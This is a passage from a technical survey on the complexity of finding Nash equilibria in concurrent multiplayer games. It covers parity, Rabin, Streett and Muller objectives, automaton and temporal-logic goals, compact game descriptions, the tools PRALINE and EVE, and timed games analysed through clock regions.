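For parity games with any number of players, the constrained problem is NP-complete if players take turns and P∥ᴺᴾ-complete if they move simultaneously. Finding a path that satisfies the constraint is hard in both cases, but the two cases differ in how hard it is to check that the threats work. With one suspect, a strategy that wins one parity game is a short certificate for the threat. With several suspects, the threat is a winning strategy in a Streett game, and short certificates for such strategies exist in general only if NP = co-NP.

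The difference is sharper if the number of players is fixed. The turn-based problem is then in UP ∩ co-UP, whereas the problem with simultaneous moves is co-NP-complete for every fixed number k ≥ 3 of players. The game with A₁, A₂ and A₃ shows that it is co-NP-hard for three players. It is in co-NP because a certificate that no suitable equilibrium exists can list, for each of the at most 2ᵏ allowed payoffs, the positions from which Adam can win, together with his strategy. It then takes polynomial time to check that no lasso with that payoff avoids all these positions.

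Reachability, safety, Büchi and co-Büchi objectives show no such gap. For a fixed number of players, an algorithm can try every payoff and track which players have already won or lost, which solves the constrained problem in polynomial time even when moves are simultaneous. *The Complexity of Concurrent Rational Synthesis* (2017) shows a similar pattern for a related problem, where one player needs a strategy that wins in every equilibrium among the others. For these four objectives, that problem is in PSPACE in general and takes polynomial time for a fixed number of players.

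### Rabin, Streett, Muller and circuits

For Rabin objectives, defeating even a single suspect is computationally hard, and additional suspects do not change the complexity class. As noted in the first section, turn-based Rabin games are in Pᴺᴾ and are NP-hard and co-NP-hard. Because turn-based games are a special case of concurrent games, the concurrent results sharpen this upper bound to P∥ᴺᴾ.

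They are also hard for that class, as a small change to the parity construction shows. The change replaces A₂ and A₃ with one player D, who chooses which literal the token visits in the clause that A₁ has picked. D wins if the token visits some literal infinitely often and its negation only finitely often, which is a Rabin objective. If the formula is satisfiable, D can win by always choosing literals that are true under a satisfying assignment. If not, A₁ defeats D by always picking a clause that is currently false. On the "unsatisfiable" branch, D alone decides whether to divert the token. Each state is now controlled by a single player, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

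In this construction, one Rabin player serves the same function as two parity players. Simultaneous moves make parity games harder because two simple objectives can act together as a more complicated one.

The problem is P∥ᴺᴾ-hard for Streett objectives because parity objectives are a special case. The upper bound is less clear. Eve defeats a single Streett player by satisfying a Rabin condition, and strategies that depend only on the current position are enough for this. When she must defeat several players, the counting algorithm no longer applies directly because she has to satisfy several Rabin conditions at once, and these do not generally combine into a single Rabin condition. Bouyer and colleagues place the problem in PSPACE by translating Streett objectives into circuits, which leaves a gap between the lower and upper bounds.

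Circuits can express any combination of conditions on the states that a play visits infinitely often, so the goal of defeating several players with circuit objectives is itself a circuit objective. Bouyer and colleagues build its circuit by copying each loser's circuit for every set of suspects that contains that player and can occur in the suspect game. They connect the copies with an "or" gate and negate the result. There are only polynomially many such sets, so the new circuit has polynomial size. Deciding whether Eve wins the resulting two-player game with one circuit objective takes polynomial space. Muller objectives translate efficiently into circuits and get the same bound. Both kinds of objective are already PSPACE-hard in two-player turn-based games, so simultaneous moves do not increase the complexity.

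### An earlier algorithm

Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig had already shown in *Rational Synthesis* (2009) that the constrained problem for pure strategies in concurrent games is decidable. They wanted to construct a system that works in an environment of rational agents. The designer proposes a strategy for every agent, and the agents follow the proposal if none of them gains by deviating. They expressed this condition in an extension of strategy logic, a language for statements about which strategies exist, and then applied a general procedure for that logic.

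The procedure takes doubly exponential time, which *Rational Synthesis* describes as no worse than ordinary synthesis, where the system has to succeed whatever the environment does. That comparison is for goals written as temporal logic formulas, which can be much shorter than equivalent automata, and translating them into automata accounts for part of the running time. Bouyer and colleagues compare the procedure with their own method for goals given as Büchi automata, which uses the suspect game and takes exponential time.

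## How do richer goals and shorter descriptions raise the cost?

Finding an equilibrium can take a lot of computation even if one player makes every decision. The amount also depends on how complicated the players' goals are and how compactly the input describes the game.

### Several goals at once

A phone user wants both a fast connection and a full battery, and may settle for a bit of each. Bouyer and colleagues model such preferences with *ordered objectives*. Each player has several targets, and a play gives the player a list with a 1 for each goal met and a 0 for each goal missed. A *preorder* ranks these lists. The main ones are:

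- *conjunction*: the player wants to meet every goal, and anything less is equally bad;
- *disjunction*: meeting one goal is enough;
- *counting*: the more goals met, the better;
- *subset*: a list is better only if it keeps every goal met in the other list and adds at least one;
- *maximise*: only the highest-numbered goal met matters;
- *lexicographic*: the first goal matters most, and later ones only break ties.

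Take the lists (1,0,0) and (0,1,1). Counting and maximise favour the second and lexicographic favours the first. The subset preorder cannot compare them.

When some lists are incomparable, equilibrium can be defined in two ways. Bouyer and colleagues require an equilibrium to give each player a result at least as good as anything that player could get by deviating. Under the subset preorder, a player who could swap (1,0,0) for (0,1,1) therefore breaks the equilibrium, although the new list is not better. Under the alternative definition, only a deviation to a strictly better result breaks the equilibrium. With the stricter definition, an equilibrium for the subset preorder is also one for every *monotonic* preorder, meaning any preorder under which meeting additional goals never makes a result worse.

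A Boolean circuit that compares two lists can express any preorder, and a monotonic circuit can express any monotonic preorder. The table gives the complexity of the constrained problem when players move simultaneously. The Büchi and reachability results come from the 2015 article by Bouyer and colleagues, and the safety results from their 2012 paper.

| Preorder | Büchi goals | Reachability goals | Safety goals |
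|---|---|---|---|
| Disjunction, maximise | P-complete | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Subset | P-complete | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Conjunction | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| Counting, lexicographic | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Monotonic circuit | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Any circuit | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

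With reachability or Büchi goals, the first two rows are no harder than the single-goal case. Under the subset preorder, for instance, a deviator breaks the equilibrium by meeting any goal that the agreed play misses, so Eve can merge the targets of all those goals into one set and keep the token away from it. Conjunctions of safety goals are also easy, because avoiding several sets is the same as avoiding their union.

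The other safety rows are hard because Eve has to visit several sets to spoil several goals, as she does against several safety players. With several players, the size of the transition table limited the number of suspects, but it does not limit the number of goals one player can have.

#### Why reachability needs more memory than Büchi

For Büchi goals with a monotonic preorder, Bouyer and colleagues show that Eve can simplify any punishing strategy to one that depends only on the current position of the suspect game. The states visited infinitely often in each new play are among those visited infinitely often in some play of the old strategy, so the deviator meets no additional goals. The problem is in NP because the simplified strategy is a short certificate, which an algorithm can check by examining the strongly connected components of the graph that remains.

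With reachability goals, a single visit counts forever, so the players may need to remember which targets the token has visited. Bouyer and colleagues illustrate this with the formula

∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ ∃x₄ (x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃) and (x₁ or x₂ or x₄) and (not x₄).

The token passes through four forks, one per variable, and at each it visits either the variable or its negation. Player B chooses at x₁ and x₃, and player A at x₂ and x₄. A has one target for each of the three clauses, made up of the literals in that clause, and wants to visit all three targets. B can prevent this by choosing "not x₁". A will then need "not x₄" for the third clause, and so must choose x₂ for the second. B then chooses x₃, and the first clause fails.

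In general, A can visit every target exactly when the quantified formula is true. Deciding whether such a formula is true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem. A good choice at one fork may depend on all the earlier choices. The matching-pennies gadget turns this two-player question into the question of whether an equilibrium exists.

Polynomial memory is also enough to solve the problem. The algorithm explores a game whose positions record every state visited so far. There are exponentially many such positions, but along any play the set of visited states only grows and the set of suspects only shrinks. A position must therefore repeat after polynomially many steps, so the algorithm can stay within polynomial memory by exploring one branch at a time.

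#### Counting is hard even in a zero-sum game

Counting Büchi goals is also harder than meeting one, even with two players with opposite interests. In another construction by Bouyer and colleagues, player B moves the token round a loop forever. In each lap, B chooses x or "not x" for every variable x, and then one literal from every clause. Player A has two targets per variable, one for each literal, and each contains all the places where B can choose that literal.

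With three variables, every lap visits at least three of A's six targets. If the formula is satisfiable, B can limit A to exactly three by always choosing literals that are true under one fixed satisfying assignment. If it is unsatisfiable, A always gets at least four. Deciding whether A can guarantee a fourth target is therefore co-NP-hard.

### Goals given by automata

Some goals depend on the order of events, such as "after every request, an answer arrives before the next request". A *deterministic Büchi automaton* can express this goal. It reads the states of the play one by one, changes its own state according to fixed rules, and accepts if it visits an accepting state infinitely often.

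The standard method adds the automata to the arena, so that each new state records the token's position and the current state of every player's automaton. With one automaton, this takes little extra computation. With 20 players whose automata have three states each, every state of the arena can become 3²⁰ states, or about 3.5 billion.

The larger game must also have the same equilibria. Bouyer and colleagues prove this using a *game simulation*, a relation between the states of two games that matches joint moves in one with joint moves in the other. Each state that the token might reach in the second game must have a matching state in the first with at least the same suspects. If the relation also preserves the players' preferences, every equilibrium of the first game yields one in the second with a matching outcome, and here the relation works in both directions.

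The problem is PSPACE-hard even if one player makes all the moves. Bouyer and colleagues let that player write a word letter by letter, and each of the other players wins if their own automaton accepts it. They can all win exactly when some word is accepted by every automaton. Even the shortest such word can be very long. If four automata accept only non-empty words whose lengths are divisible by 2, 3, 5 and 7 respectively, the shortest word they all accept has 210 letters, and this length grows exponentially as more primes are added. The short lassos that serve as certificates for simpler goals may therefore not exist.

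#### Is the problem EXPTIME-complete?

The published results differ on the problem's exact complexity for deterministic Büchi automata. In the abstract of their 2011 conference paper, Bouyer and colleagues call it EXPTIME-complete. The 2015 article, which extends that paper, proves only that it is PSPACE-hard and in EXPTIME, and gives no reason for the change.

The 2015 statement is the more reliable one, and the limit on suspects is a reason to doubt the older one. After a deviation, Eve only has to track the automata of the remaining suspects, and there are at most log₂ N of them if the transition table has N entries. With q states per automaton, tracking them multiplies the size of the suspect game by at most q^(log₂ N), which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. An algorithm can guess the agreed play one step at a time, storing only the current state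 of each automaton, and solve one suspect game for each possible deviation.

If the problem were EXPTIME-complete, every problem in EXPTIME would have an algorithm that uses only this much memory, which would be surprising. When players take turns, only one player is a suspect after a deviation, so the same algorithm needs only polynomial memory, and the constrained problem is PSPACE-complete.

According to the 2011 abstract, the problem is PSPACE-complete for *1-weak* automata, which never return to a state after leaving it. An automaton that records the set of states visited so far is 1-weak, and Bouyer and colleagues used one in 2012 for ordered reachability goals.

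### Describing the game more briefly

The limit on suspects holds because the input contains the full transition table. That table grows exponentially with the number of players, even when the rule behind it is simple, such as "if anyone presses the button, go to the alarm state; otherwise stay".

Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby proposed a more compact format in 2008. It lists pairs of a formula and a next state. The formulas describe the players' actions, and the first one that is true determines where the token goes. The alarm rule needs only two pairs in this format. No format can shorten every table, because there are too many different tables, but rules that people write down are usually short.

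Bouyer and colleagues prove that, with this format, the constrained problem is PSPACE-hard for reachability, safety and Büchi goals. For Büchi goals, it takes polynomial time if the input contains the full table instead.

#### The list of suspects as a memory

In the proof, the set of suspects stores the values of the variables in a quantified formula. The main player is called Vera, and each variable xₖ has two more players, Aₖ and Bₖ. If everybody follows the plan, the token goes straight to a state u, where Vera wins and all the others lose. The others all want to reach a state w.

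Suppose one of the others deviates. The transition rules depend on whether an odd or even number of players chose a certain action, so almost any player could have changed the result alone.

1. The token passes through the variables in order. The deviator chooses the values of the universal variables, and Vera chooses those of the existential ones.
2. Every player except Vera and Bₖ could alone have brought the token through "xₖ is true", so that step removes Bₖ from the suspects. Likewise, "xₖ is false" removes Aₖ.
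3. The deviator picks a clause, and Vera points to a literal in it that she says is true.
4. If she points to xₖ, player Bₖ may send the token to w. If she points to "not xₖ", player Aₖ may.

If Vera tells the truth, the player who gets this choice is no longer a suspect, so they cannot be the deviator. If she lies, that player could be the deviator and would win. So an equilibrium in which Vera wins exists exactly when the formula is true. With 50 variables, the set of suspects can encode 2⁵⁰ assignments. A full table would have to be exponentially large to allow this encoding.

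### Goals written in temporal logic

Engineers often write requirements in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which adds the operators "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. These can also express "eventually" and "always", as in "always, if there is a request, then eventually there is an answer". *Model checking* means deciding whether every run of a system satisfies such a formula.

*Rational verification* is the same problem, restricted to the runs that can result from an equilibrium. Its main problem, *E-Nash*, is to decide whether some equilibrium outcome satisfies a given formula φ. The constrained existence problem is a special case in which φ specifies which players' goals must hold and which must fail. Brice notes that some authors use "rational verification" to mean the constrained existence problem itself. To check that φ holds in every equilibrium (the *A-Nash* problem), an algorithm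 can search for an equilibrium outcome that satisfies "not φ".

*On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) reports that E-Nash with LTL goals is 2EXPTIME-complete. 2EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time, such as 2^(2ⁿ) steps for inputs of size n, which is about 4.3 billion steps for n = 5 and a 309-digit number for n = 10. E-Nash has this complexity whether the input is an explicit graph or a short program. Two-player zero-sum games with LTL goals are already 2EXPTIME-complete, so neither more players nor a shorter description raises the complexity.

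#### Separating the logic from the strategy

The complexity of translating LTL formulas into automata can hide the complexity of finding the equilibrium. *Nash Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Multiagent Concurrent Games* (Rajasekaran and Vardi, 2021) separates the two by giving each player's goal directly as a deterministic automaton on finite words. A player wins if their automaton accepts some finite beginning of the play.

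Rajasekaran and Vardi study *iterated Boolean games*, in which the state is the joint choice that the players just made, so everybody can see who deviated. The algorithm solves one safety game for each player who should lose and then searches for a play in which exactly the chosen players win. The problem is PSPACE-complete, whereas an earlier algorithm for goals written as formulas took doubly exponential time. Rajasekaran and Vardi attribute the difference to the translation from formulas to automata.

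*Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) uses reachability goals and a new compact game model for the same reason. It studies a different question, whether a given strategy profile is an equilibrium in a game with chance moves and a finite horizon. Its results include a polynomial-space bound for equilibria whose threats must be credible.

#### A cheaper fragment

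Gutierrez and colleagues lower the computational complexity by restricting goals to *GR(1)* formulas. These have the form "if each of these conditions holds infinitely often, then each of those does too". For example, a server's goal might be to answer every client again and again, provided the network keeps coming back up. In their model, strategies can depend on the actions played, so the players always know who deviated. Their algorithm has four steps.

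1. Choose a set of winners.
2. For each loser, compute the states from which the other players can stop that loser.
3. Delete all other states, and every joint move from which a loser could deviate to one of the deleted states.
4. Search what is left for a path that satisfies φ and all the winners' goals.

The second step takes polynomial time because adding two counters to the arena turns a GR(1) goal into a Streett objective with a single pair. The fourth step is a model-checking problem, which takes polynomial space if φ is an LTL formula. E-Nash is then PSPACE-complete. It is PSPACE-hard because, if every player has a goal that always holds, every play is an equilibrium outcome and only the model-checking problem remains. If φ is also a GR(1) formula, the whole algorithm runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of players.

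### Tools

*PRALINE*, a program that Romain Brenguier wrote at the French computer science laboratory LSV, looks for pure equilibria in concurrent games. Its input is a short text file that declares integer variables, lists each player's legal actions, specifies how the actions change the variables, and gives a formula for each player's payoff in each state. Each player tries to maximise the highest payoff that occurs infinitely often. This objective is equivalent to a list of Büchi goals with the maximise preorder, and PRALINE implements the polynomial-time algorithm for that case.

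In one example, two phones can each raise their transmission power from 0 to 1 and then to 2. More power improves a phone's signal but uses energy and interferes with the other phone. PRALINE builds a game with 9 states and 25 edges and finds two equilibria.

| Final power levels | Phone 1's payoff | Phone 2's payoff | Equilibrium outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 110 | 110 | yes |
| 2 and 1 | 131 | 76 | no, phone 2 would raise its power |
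| 2 and 2 | 94 | 94 | yes |

A user can play against the computed strategy. If phone 1 raises its power to 2 when both should stay at 1, PRALINE identifies phone 1 as the only suspect and has phone 2 raise its power as well. Phone 1 gets 131 for one round and 94 from then on, so it gains nothing by deviating.

PRALINE's web page gives the sizes of its example games but no running times. Still, the phone example shows how quickly a short description can expand. Each phone multiplies the size of the transition table by 5, because it has two choices at levels 0 and 1 and one at level 2. Ten phones would need 5¹⁰ entries, almost 10 million, although the file would be only a few dozen lines longer.

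*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) describes EVE (Equilibrium Verification Environment), a tool that takes LTL goals. Users describe a system in the Simple Reactive Modules Language as a collection of independent components, one for each player. EVE solves parity games to decide whether a game has an equilibrium, whether a formula holds in some or all equilibria, and what strategies the players should use.

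PRALINE uses the suspect game, in which players see only states. EVE lets strategies depend on the actions played, so merging bisimilar states cannot change EVE's answers. The two tools can therefore give different answers for the same system, as they do on the earlier three-player game with merged states.

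## How are equilibria found when players choose real-valued delays?

In the games so far, nothing depends on how long a step takes. But a phone that tries again after a failed transmission must choose how long to wait, and the phone that waits the shortest time gets the channel. A delay can be any real number, so each player has infinitely many actions. Grouping the clock values into finitely many classes solves this problem by giving a finite concurrent game whose equilibria match those of the original game.

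### Automata with clocks

A *timed automaton* is a finite graph with a finite set of *clocks*. Its nodes are called *locations*. All clocks start at 0 and run at the same speed. Each edge has two labels:

- a *guard*, which compares clocks with whole numbers and must hold at the moment the automaton follows the edge;
- a *reset*, which lists the clocks that the edge sets back to 0.

For example, a website sends a login code that is valid for 30 seconds. The edge "send code" resets a clock x, the edge "accept code" has the guard x ≤ 30, and the edge "code expired" has the guard x > 30. Time passes in locations, and following an edge takes no time. A *configuration* consists of a location and the value of every clock, such as "waiting for the code, x = 12.5".

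In a *timed game*, each edge belongs to a player. In every round, each player proposes a delay and one of their own edges whose guard will hold after that delay. A player who has no such edge proposes nothing. The shortest proposed delay elapses, and the game then follows the edge proposed with it.

A timed game is a concurrent game whose states are the configurations and whose actions are pairs of a delay and an edge. Both sets are infinite, but the definitions of strategies, plays and Nash equilibria don't change. Brenguier (2009) observed in *Calcul des équilibres de Nash dans les jeux temporisés* that nobody had yet asked about equilibria in timed games. He assumed that at least one player can move in every reachable configuration.

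Some timed games are turn-based, so a single player in each location chooses both the delay and the edge. In general, though, Bouyer and colleagues note that the shortest delay determines whose turn it is.

### A race with no earliest moment

Suppose a timed game has one clock x and two players, A and B. In the first location, each player has one edge to their own goal, where the game then stays.

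If both guards are 0 < x < 1, the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. Say A proposes 0.4 and B proposes 0.6. A wins, but B could have won by proposing 0.2. A would then do better with 0.1. The slower player can always win by halving the other's delay, and there is no smallest delay.

If both guards are x ≥ 1 and A wins ties, there is an equilibrium in which A proposes a delay of exactly 1. B cannot act earlier, and A wins if B acts at the same moment, so B's strategy makes no difference.

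The second answer depends on the tie rule, which varies across the literature. Brenguier lets player 1 win ties. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Prabhu (2010), in *Timed Parity Games*, allow either edge to be followed after a tie. A strategy profile may then have several possible outcomes, so the usual definition of an equilibrium no longer applies. For this case, Brenguier uses a *pseudo-Nash equilibrium*, which is a strategy profile together with one of its possible plays. No player may prefer another play that could result, under any resolution of ties, from the original strategies or from that player alone changing strategy.

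With this notion, the game with guards x ≥ 1 no longer has an equilibrium. If both players propose 1, either may win, and the loser prefers the other possible play. If at most one player proposes 1, a losing player could propose 1 instead and possibly win.

| Guard on both edges | A wins ties | Ties can go either way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 < x < 1 | no pure equilibrium | no pseudo-Nash equilibrium |
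| x ≥ 1 | A wins by acting at x = 1 | no pseudo-Nash equilibrium |

### Grouping clock values into regions

To make the game finite, algorithms group configurations that have the same possible futures. For each clock, take the largest number that any guard compares it with. Two configurations belong to the same *region* if they have the same location and satisfy three conditions:

- each clock has the same whole part in both, or is above its largest number in both;
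- the clocks that are not above their largest numbers have their fractional parts in the same order;
- the same clocks, among these, have whole-number values.

In a game with two clocks, x and y, where the largest constant they are compared with is 1, the values x = 0.3, y = 0.6 lie in the same region as x = 0.1, y = 0.9. In both cases y reaches 1 first, so the guard "x < 1 and y = 1" will eventually hold if the players wait. The values x = 0.6, y = 0.3 lie in another region, where x reaches 1 first and the guard will not hold unless an edge resets a clock.

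Configurations in the same region satisfy the same guards and pass through the same regions in the same order as time passes, although the exact delays may differ. Every path of the timed automaton therefore has a matching path through the regions. As *Timed Games with Bounded Window Parity Objectives* (2022) notes, this is enough to check any property that depends only on locations or regions.

With one clock whose largest number is 1, each location has four regions: x = 0, 0 < x < 1, x = 1 and x > 1. If the largest number is 1,000, there are 2,002 regions, although writing that number takes only a few digits. More clocks add further regions. For example, ten clocks with different values between 0 and 1 can be in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders. Chatterjee and colleagues give the bound

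|L| · ∏ₓ (cₓ + 1) · |C|! · 4^|C|,

where L is the set of locations, C is the set of clocks and cₓ is the largest number for clock x. For one location and two clocks with largest number 1, the bound is 128, while the exact number is 18. The number of regions is always finite but can be exponential in the size of the automaton.

### The region game

In the region game, the players propose regions instead of exact delays. For example, a player might propose to follow an edge when x = 1, or at some point while 0 < x < 1. If the proposed regions differ, the player who proposed the earlier one moves. If they are the same, the result depends on whether time can pass inside the region.

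- The region x = 1 lasts only an instant, so both players act at the same moment and the tie rule decides.
- The region 0 < x < 1 is *open*, meaning that time can pass inside it. Either player could act before the other, so the region game allows both results.

If A wins ties, Brenguier also gives A a special action for moving immediately. Nobody can act before a delay of 0, so this action ensures that A moves first, even inside an open region.

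In one of his examples, both players have an edge with guard 0 < x ≤ 1, and A wins ties. At x = 0, the region game has the following results.

| | B acts while 0 < x < 1 | B acts at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **A acts while 0 < x < 1** | A's edge or B's edge | A's edge |
| **A acts at x = 1** | B's edge | A's edge |

If each player wants the game to follow their own edge, no cell gives a pseudo-Nash equilibrium. The top left cell has two possible results, and the loser in each prefers the other result. In the other cells, the loser could switch to acting while 0 < x < 1, and might then move first. This agrees with the halving argument.

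The region game must allow two results when both players choose the same open region. If it always let A win in that case, it would have an equilibrium in which A acts while 0 < x < 1. The timed game has no such equilibrium, because B can always act a little earlier.

Bouyer and colleagues extended the method to any number of players in 2010, also by building a finite concurrent game. With more players, a player proposing an open region need only add whether they plan to act first, second or later. If the first player no longer acts first, the second player's edge decides what happens. Anyone else can affect the result only by moving ahead of the first player. The order of the players after the second therefore does not matter when only one player deviates.

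### Why the equilibria match

Brenguier proves that a two-player timed game in which player 1 wins ties has a Nash equilibrium exactly when its region game has a pseudo-Nash equilibrium. The result assumes that the players' preferences depend only on which regions the play visits. The proof translates strategies between the two games in both directions.

The translation from the timed game to the region game assigns one timed history to each region history. For region histories along the equilibrium outcome, this is the matching prefix of the outcome. Each player then proposes the region that their timed strategy would reach after the assigned history. Any play a deviator can produce in the region game matches one they could already produce in the timed game.

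In the other direction, the players must turn regions into exact delays. If both propose the same open region, the player who moves first in the agreed play chooses an earlier delay, such as 0.4, and the other chooses a later one, such as 0.6. The second player can still deviate by acting at 0.2, but the region game already includes this possible result.

#### What exact clock values reveal

With three or more players, merging configurations could also remove equilibria. In an earlier example, a tool merged two states that behaved alike, and the game lost every equilibrium because the players had used the difference between those states to tell who deviated. Exact clock values can give players the same kind of information.

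Suppose A should act at time 0.4 and B at time 0.6, and each also has an edge to a location w. If the game reaches w at time 0.5, only A can have deviated, since A should have moved at 0.4. If it reaches w at time 0.3, either player could have deviated. The region game records only that the game reached w while 0 < x < 1, so it always treats both players as suspects.

This makes no difference because the deviator chooses when to deviate. A could deviate at 0.3 instead of 0.5, so the other players need a response that works when both are suspects. They can use the same response at 0.5.

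The game simulation from the earlier discussion of automaton goals captures this idea, because it matches each state the token might reach in the second game with a state of the first that has at least the same suspects. For example, let the first game be the timed game G and the second its region game G′. The state of G′ could be "w while 0 < x < 1", and the matching state of G is arrival in w at 0.3, which has the same two suspects.

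To prove that equilibria carry over, Bouyer and colleagues copy the equilibrium strategies from G to G′. If a player could then gain by deviating in G′, that player would be a suspect for the new play, and therefore also for a matching play in G. The player could produce this matching play by deviating in G, and would gain there too if preferences agree in the two games. This contradicts the fact that the original strategies form an equilibrium.

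A similar argument works in the other direction, from the region game to the timed game, because the suspects for a region include every player who could have reached it at any moment.

### What it costs for reachability objectives

The region game lets an algorithm use the suspect game on a finite arena. Because a joint move involving an open region may have several results, a player is a suspect if one of their actions could have led to the new state. If the agreed joint move itself leads to an unexpected state, every player remains a suspect, as the definition of a pseudo-Nash equilibrium requires.

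The constrained existence problem for finite reachability games is NP-complete and can be solved by a guess-and-check algorithm. Running that algorithm on an exponentially large region game would only give a nondeterministic exponential-time bound. A deterministic algorithm can also run in exponential time by trying every set of losing players.

1. Build the region game and its suspect game.
2. For each set of losers that the constraint allows, compute the positions from which Eve can keep the token away from every suspected loser's target.
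3. Among these positions, search for an infinite path on which Adam always obeys and every intended winner reaches their target. Alongside each position, record which of them have already done so.

With k players there are at most 2ᵏ sets of losers, and the search needs at most 2ᵏ copies of the positions. If the suspect game has S positions, the total time is at most 4ᵏ times a polynomial in S. For five players, the factor 4ᵏ is 1,024.

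S is also only exponential. Suppose there are 2ᵖ regions, where p is polynomial in the size of the input. With k players, the transition table has on the order of 2^(p(k+1)) entries, times a factor, at most exponential in k, for the choice of edges. Even if all 2ᵏ sets of suspects occur, the exponent remains polynomial. The algorithm therefore runs in exponential time, and the problem is in EXPTIME.

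#### Two clocks are enough to make it hard

The problem is also EXPTIME-hard, because two-player timed reachability games already are. In *Reachability-time games on timed automata*, Jurdziński and Trivedi (2009) study games in which one player wants to reach a goal quickly and the other wants to delay the first player. They prove, by a reduction from *countdown games*, that these games are EXPTIME-complete for automata with at least two clocks.

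A countdown game starts with a total, such as 1,000, and a graph whose edges carry positive whole numbers. In each round, the first player names a number on an edge leaving the current state. The second player picks one of those edges with that number, and the number is subtracted from the total. The first player wins if the total reaches exactly 0.

A timed game can represent this with two clocks. Clock x never resets, so it measures the total time, and clock y resets in every round. To name 7, the first player takes an edge that has the guard y = 7 and resets y. The second player must then choose an edge while y is still 0. The goal has the guard x = 1,000. The numbers take few digits to write, but the play can pass through exponentially many values of x.

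Only one player has edges at each location in this game, so the hardness does not come from the race to act first. As in finite games, the question of whether the first player can force a win becomes an equilibrium problem if the second player has an empty target and is therefore indifferent to the outcome. The game then has an equilibrium in which the first player loses if and only if the first player cannot force a win.

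Brihaye and Goeminne (2020), in *On Subgame Perfect Equilibria in Turn-Based Reachability Timed Games*, list the constrained problem for Nash equilibria in concurrent timed reachability games as EXPTIME-complete. In finite games, moving from zero-sum reachability games to equilibria with many players raises the complexity from P-complete to NP-complete. In timed games both problems are EXPTIME-complete, because the exponential number of regions already accounts for the extra complexity.

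### Other objectives

The same method works for any algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the arena and exponential only in the number of players and the description of their goals. Büchi objectives are the simplest case, since the constrained problem takes polynomial time on finite concurrent games. It therefore takes exponential time on a region game.

For Rabin objectives, Bouyer and colleagues give a deterministic algorithm that also tries each of the 2ᵏ payoffs. Its running time contains the factor T^(3K), where T is the size of the transition table and K is the total number of Rabin pairs. If T = 2^q with q polynomial, then T^(3K) = 2^(3qK), whose exponent is still polynomial. The problem therefore stays in EXPTIME with a Rabin or parity condition on the locations.

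Brenguier's doctoral thesis, *Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2012), develops the reduction from timed to concurrent games more generally. It gives algorithms for classical objectives, then allows more quantitative preferences, and studies the complexity of the resulting problems. It also presents a tool that implements one of the algorithms.

Regions can also express some deadlines. To require a player to reach a goal within five time units, the modeller can add a clock that never resets and allow the player's winning edge only while that clock is at most 5. Regions cannot express a preference for reaching the goal as soon as possible, because two plays through the same regions may take different amounts of time. Preferences based on accumulated costs can make the existence problem undecidable.

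### Two players and two turn-based games

Another method, for two-player games, does not use suspects. Bouyer, Brenguier and Markey (2010), in *Computing Equilibria in Two-Player Timed Games via Turn-Based Finite Games*, convert a timed game into two finite turn-based games whose equilibria correspond to those of the original. Brenguier's 2009 report gives the construction in detail.

When both players choose the same open region, the region game does not determine who moves first. The method therefore uses two copies of the game, one in which A decides who moves first in these cases and one in which B decides. Each copy is deterministic.

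Each copy can then be converted into a turn-based game. In each state, the possible actions are ordered in time, and the earlier of two proposed actions determines the next state regardless of the other. The turn-based game goes through the actions in this order, and the owner of each one chooses whether to act or wait. The owner of a later action learns that the earlier player has waited, but this doesn't matter because the later action would not have counted if the earlier player had acted.

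A strategy profile corresponds to an equilibrium of the timed game only if it is an equilibrium in both copies, with the same path and the same choices of region and edge. In the race with guards 0 < x < 1, A wins every equilibrium of the first copy and B wins every equilibrium of the second, so the copies have no equilibrium in common. If the guards are instead x ≥ 1 and A wins ties, A wins in both copies by acting at x = 1.

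When players only win or lose, Brenguier gives simple tests for the possible payoffs.

- Both players win: any play where both win is an equilibrium outcome.
- Both lose: such an equilibrium exists exactly when B can stop A in the copy where A has the advantage, and A can stop B in the copy where B has it.
- Only A wins: it is enough to find an equilibrium with this payoff in the copy where B has the advantage, since B is the player who might want to deviate.

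Chatterjee and colleagues also reduce two-player zero-sum timed parity games to finite turn-based games. They say this is possible because simultaneous moves in a timed game are limited, with the players competing only over timing. They first enlarge the region graph to handle plays in which time stops, and their turn-based game has eight times as many states as the enlarged graph.

### Plays in which time stops

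A play with infinitely many moves can take a finite amount of time. For example, if the delays are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the clock never reaches 1. Such a play is called *Zeno*. Time *diverges* in a play if the sum of its delays is infinite. Brenguier's 2009 model doesn't restrict this sum, so a player can use a Zeno play as a threat.

Suppose A reaches its goal by taking an edge with guard x = 1. In the same location, B has a self-loop with guard x < 1 that does not reset x, and B has no goal. If B always proposes half of the time left until x = 1, then x never reaches 1 and A can never take its edge. The region game, which contains this play as a loop that stays forever in the region 0 < x < 1, has an equilibrium in which A loses.

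In a physical system, B cannot prevent one o'clock from arriving by acting more and more often. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore adopt a rule from *The Element of Surprise in Timed Games*, which de Alfaro, Faella, Henzinger, Majumdar and Stoelinga published in 2003. A player wins in either of two cases:

- time diverges and the play meets the player's objective;
- time does not diverge, and the player is to blame for only finitely many steps.

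A player is to blame for a step if their proposal had the shortest delay, or tied for it, and led to the new configuration. Under this rule, A can force a win in the example by always proposing to act at x = 1. If B moves for ever, B is to blame and A wins, and if B stops, A reaches the goal. The equilibrium in which A loses therefore no longer exists.

Other definitions handle only part of the problem. Chatterjee and colleagues note that many earlier papers assume the game's structure prevents players from stopping time. Another approach requires a player to meet the objective even if the opponent stops time. This works for safety objectives, but an opponent can then defeat any reachability objective by stopping time, as B does here.

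To decide whether time diverges, an algorithm can add a clock that restarts after each full time unit and check whether it restarts infinitely often. It also has to record which player is to blame if time converges. For a two-player game with |C| clocks and d parity numbers, Chatterjee and colleagues enlarge the region graph by a factor of 32 · |C| · d (128 for two clocks and two parity numbers) and use two more parity numbers.

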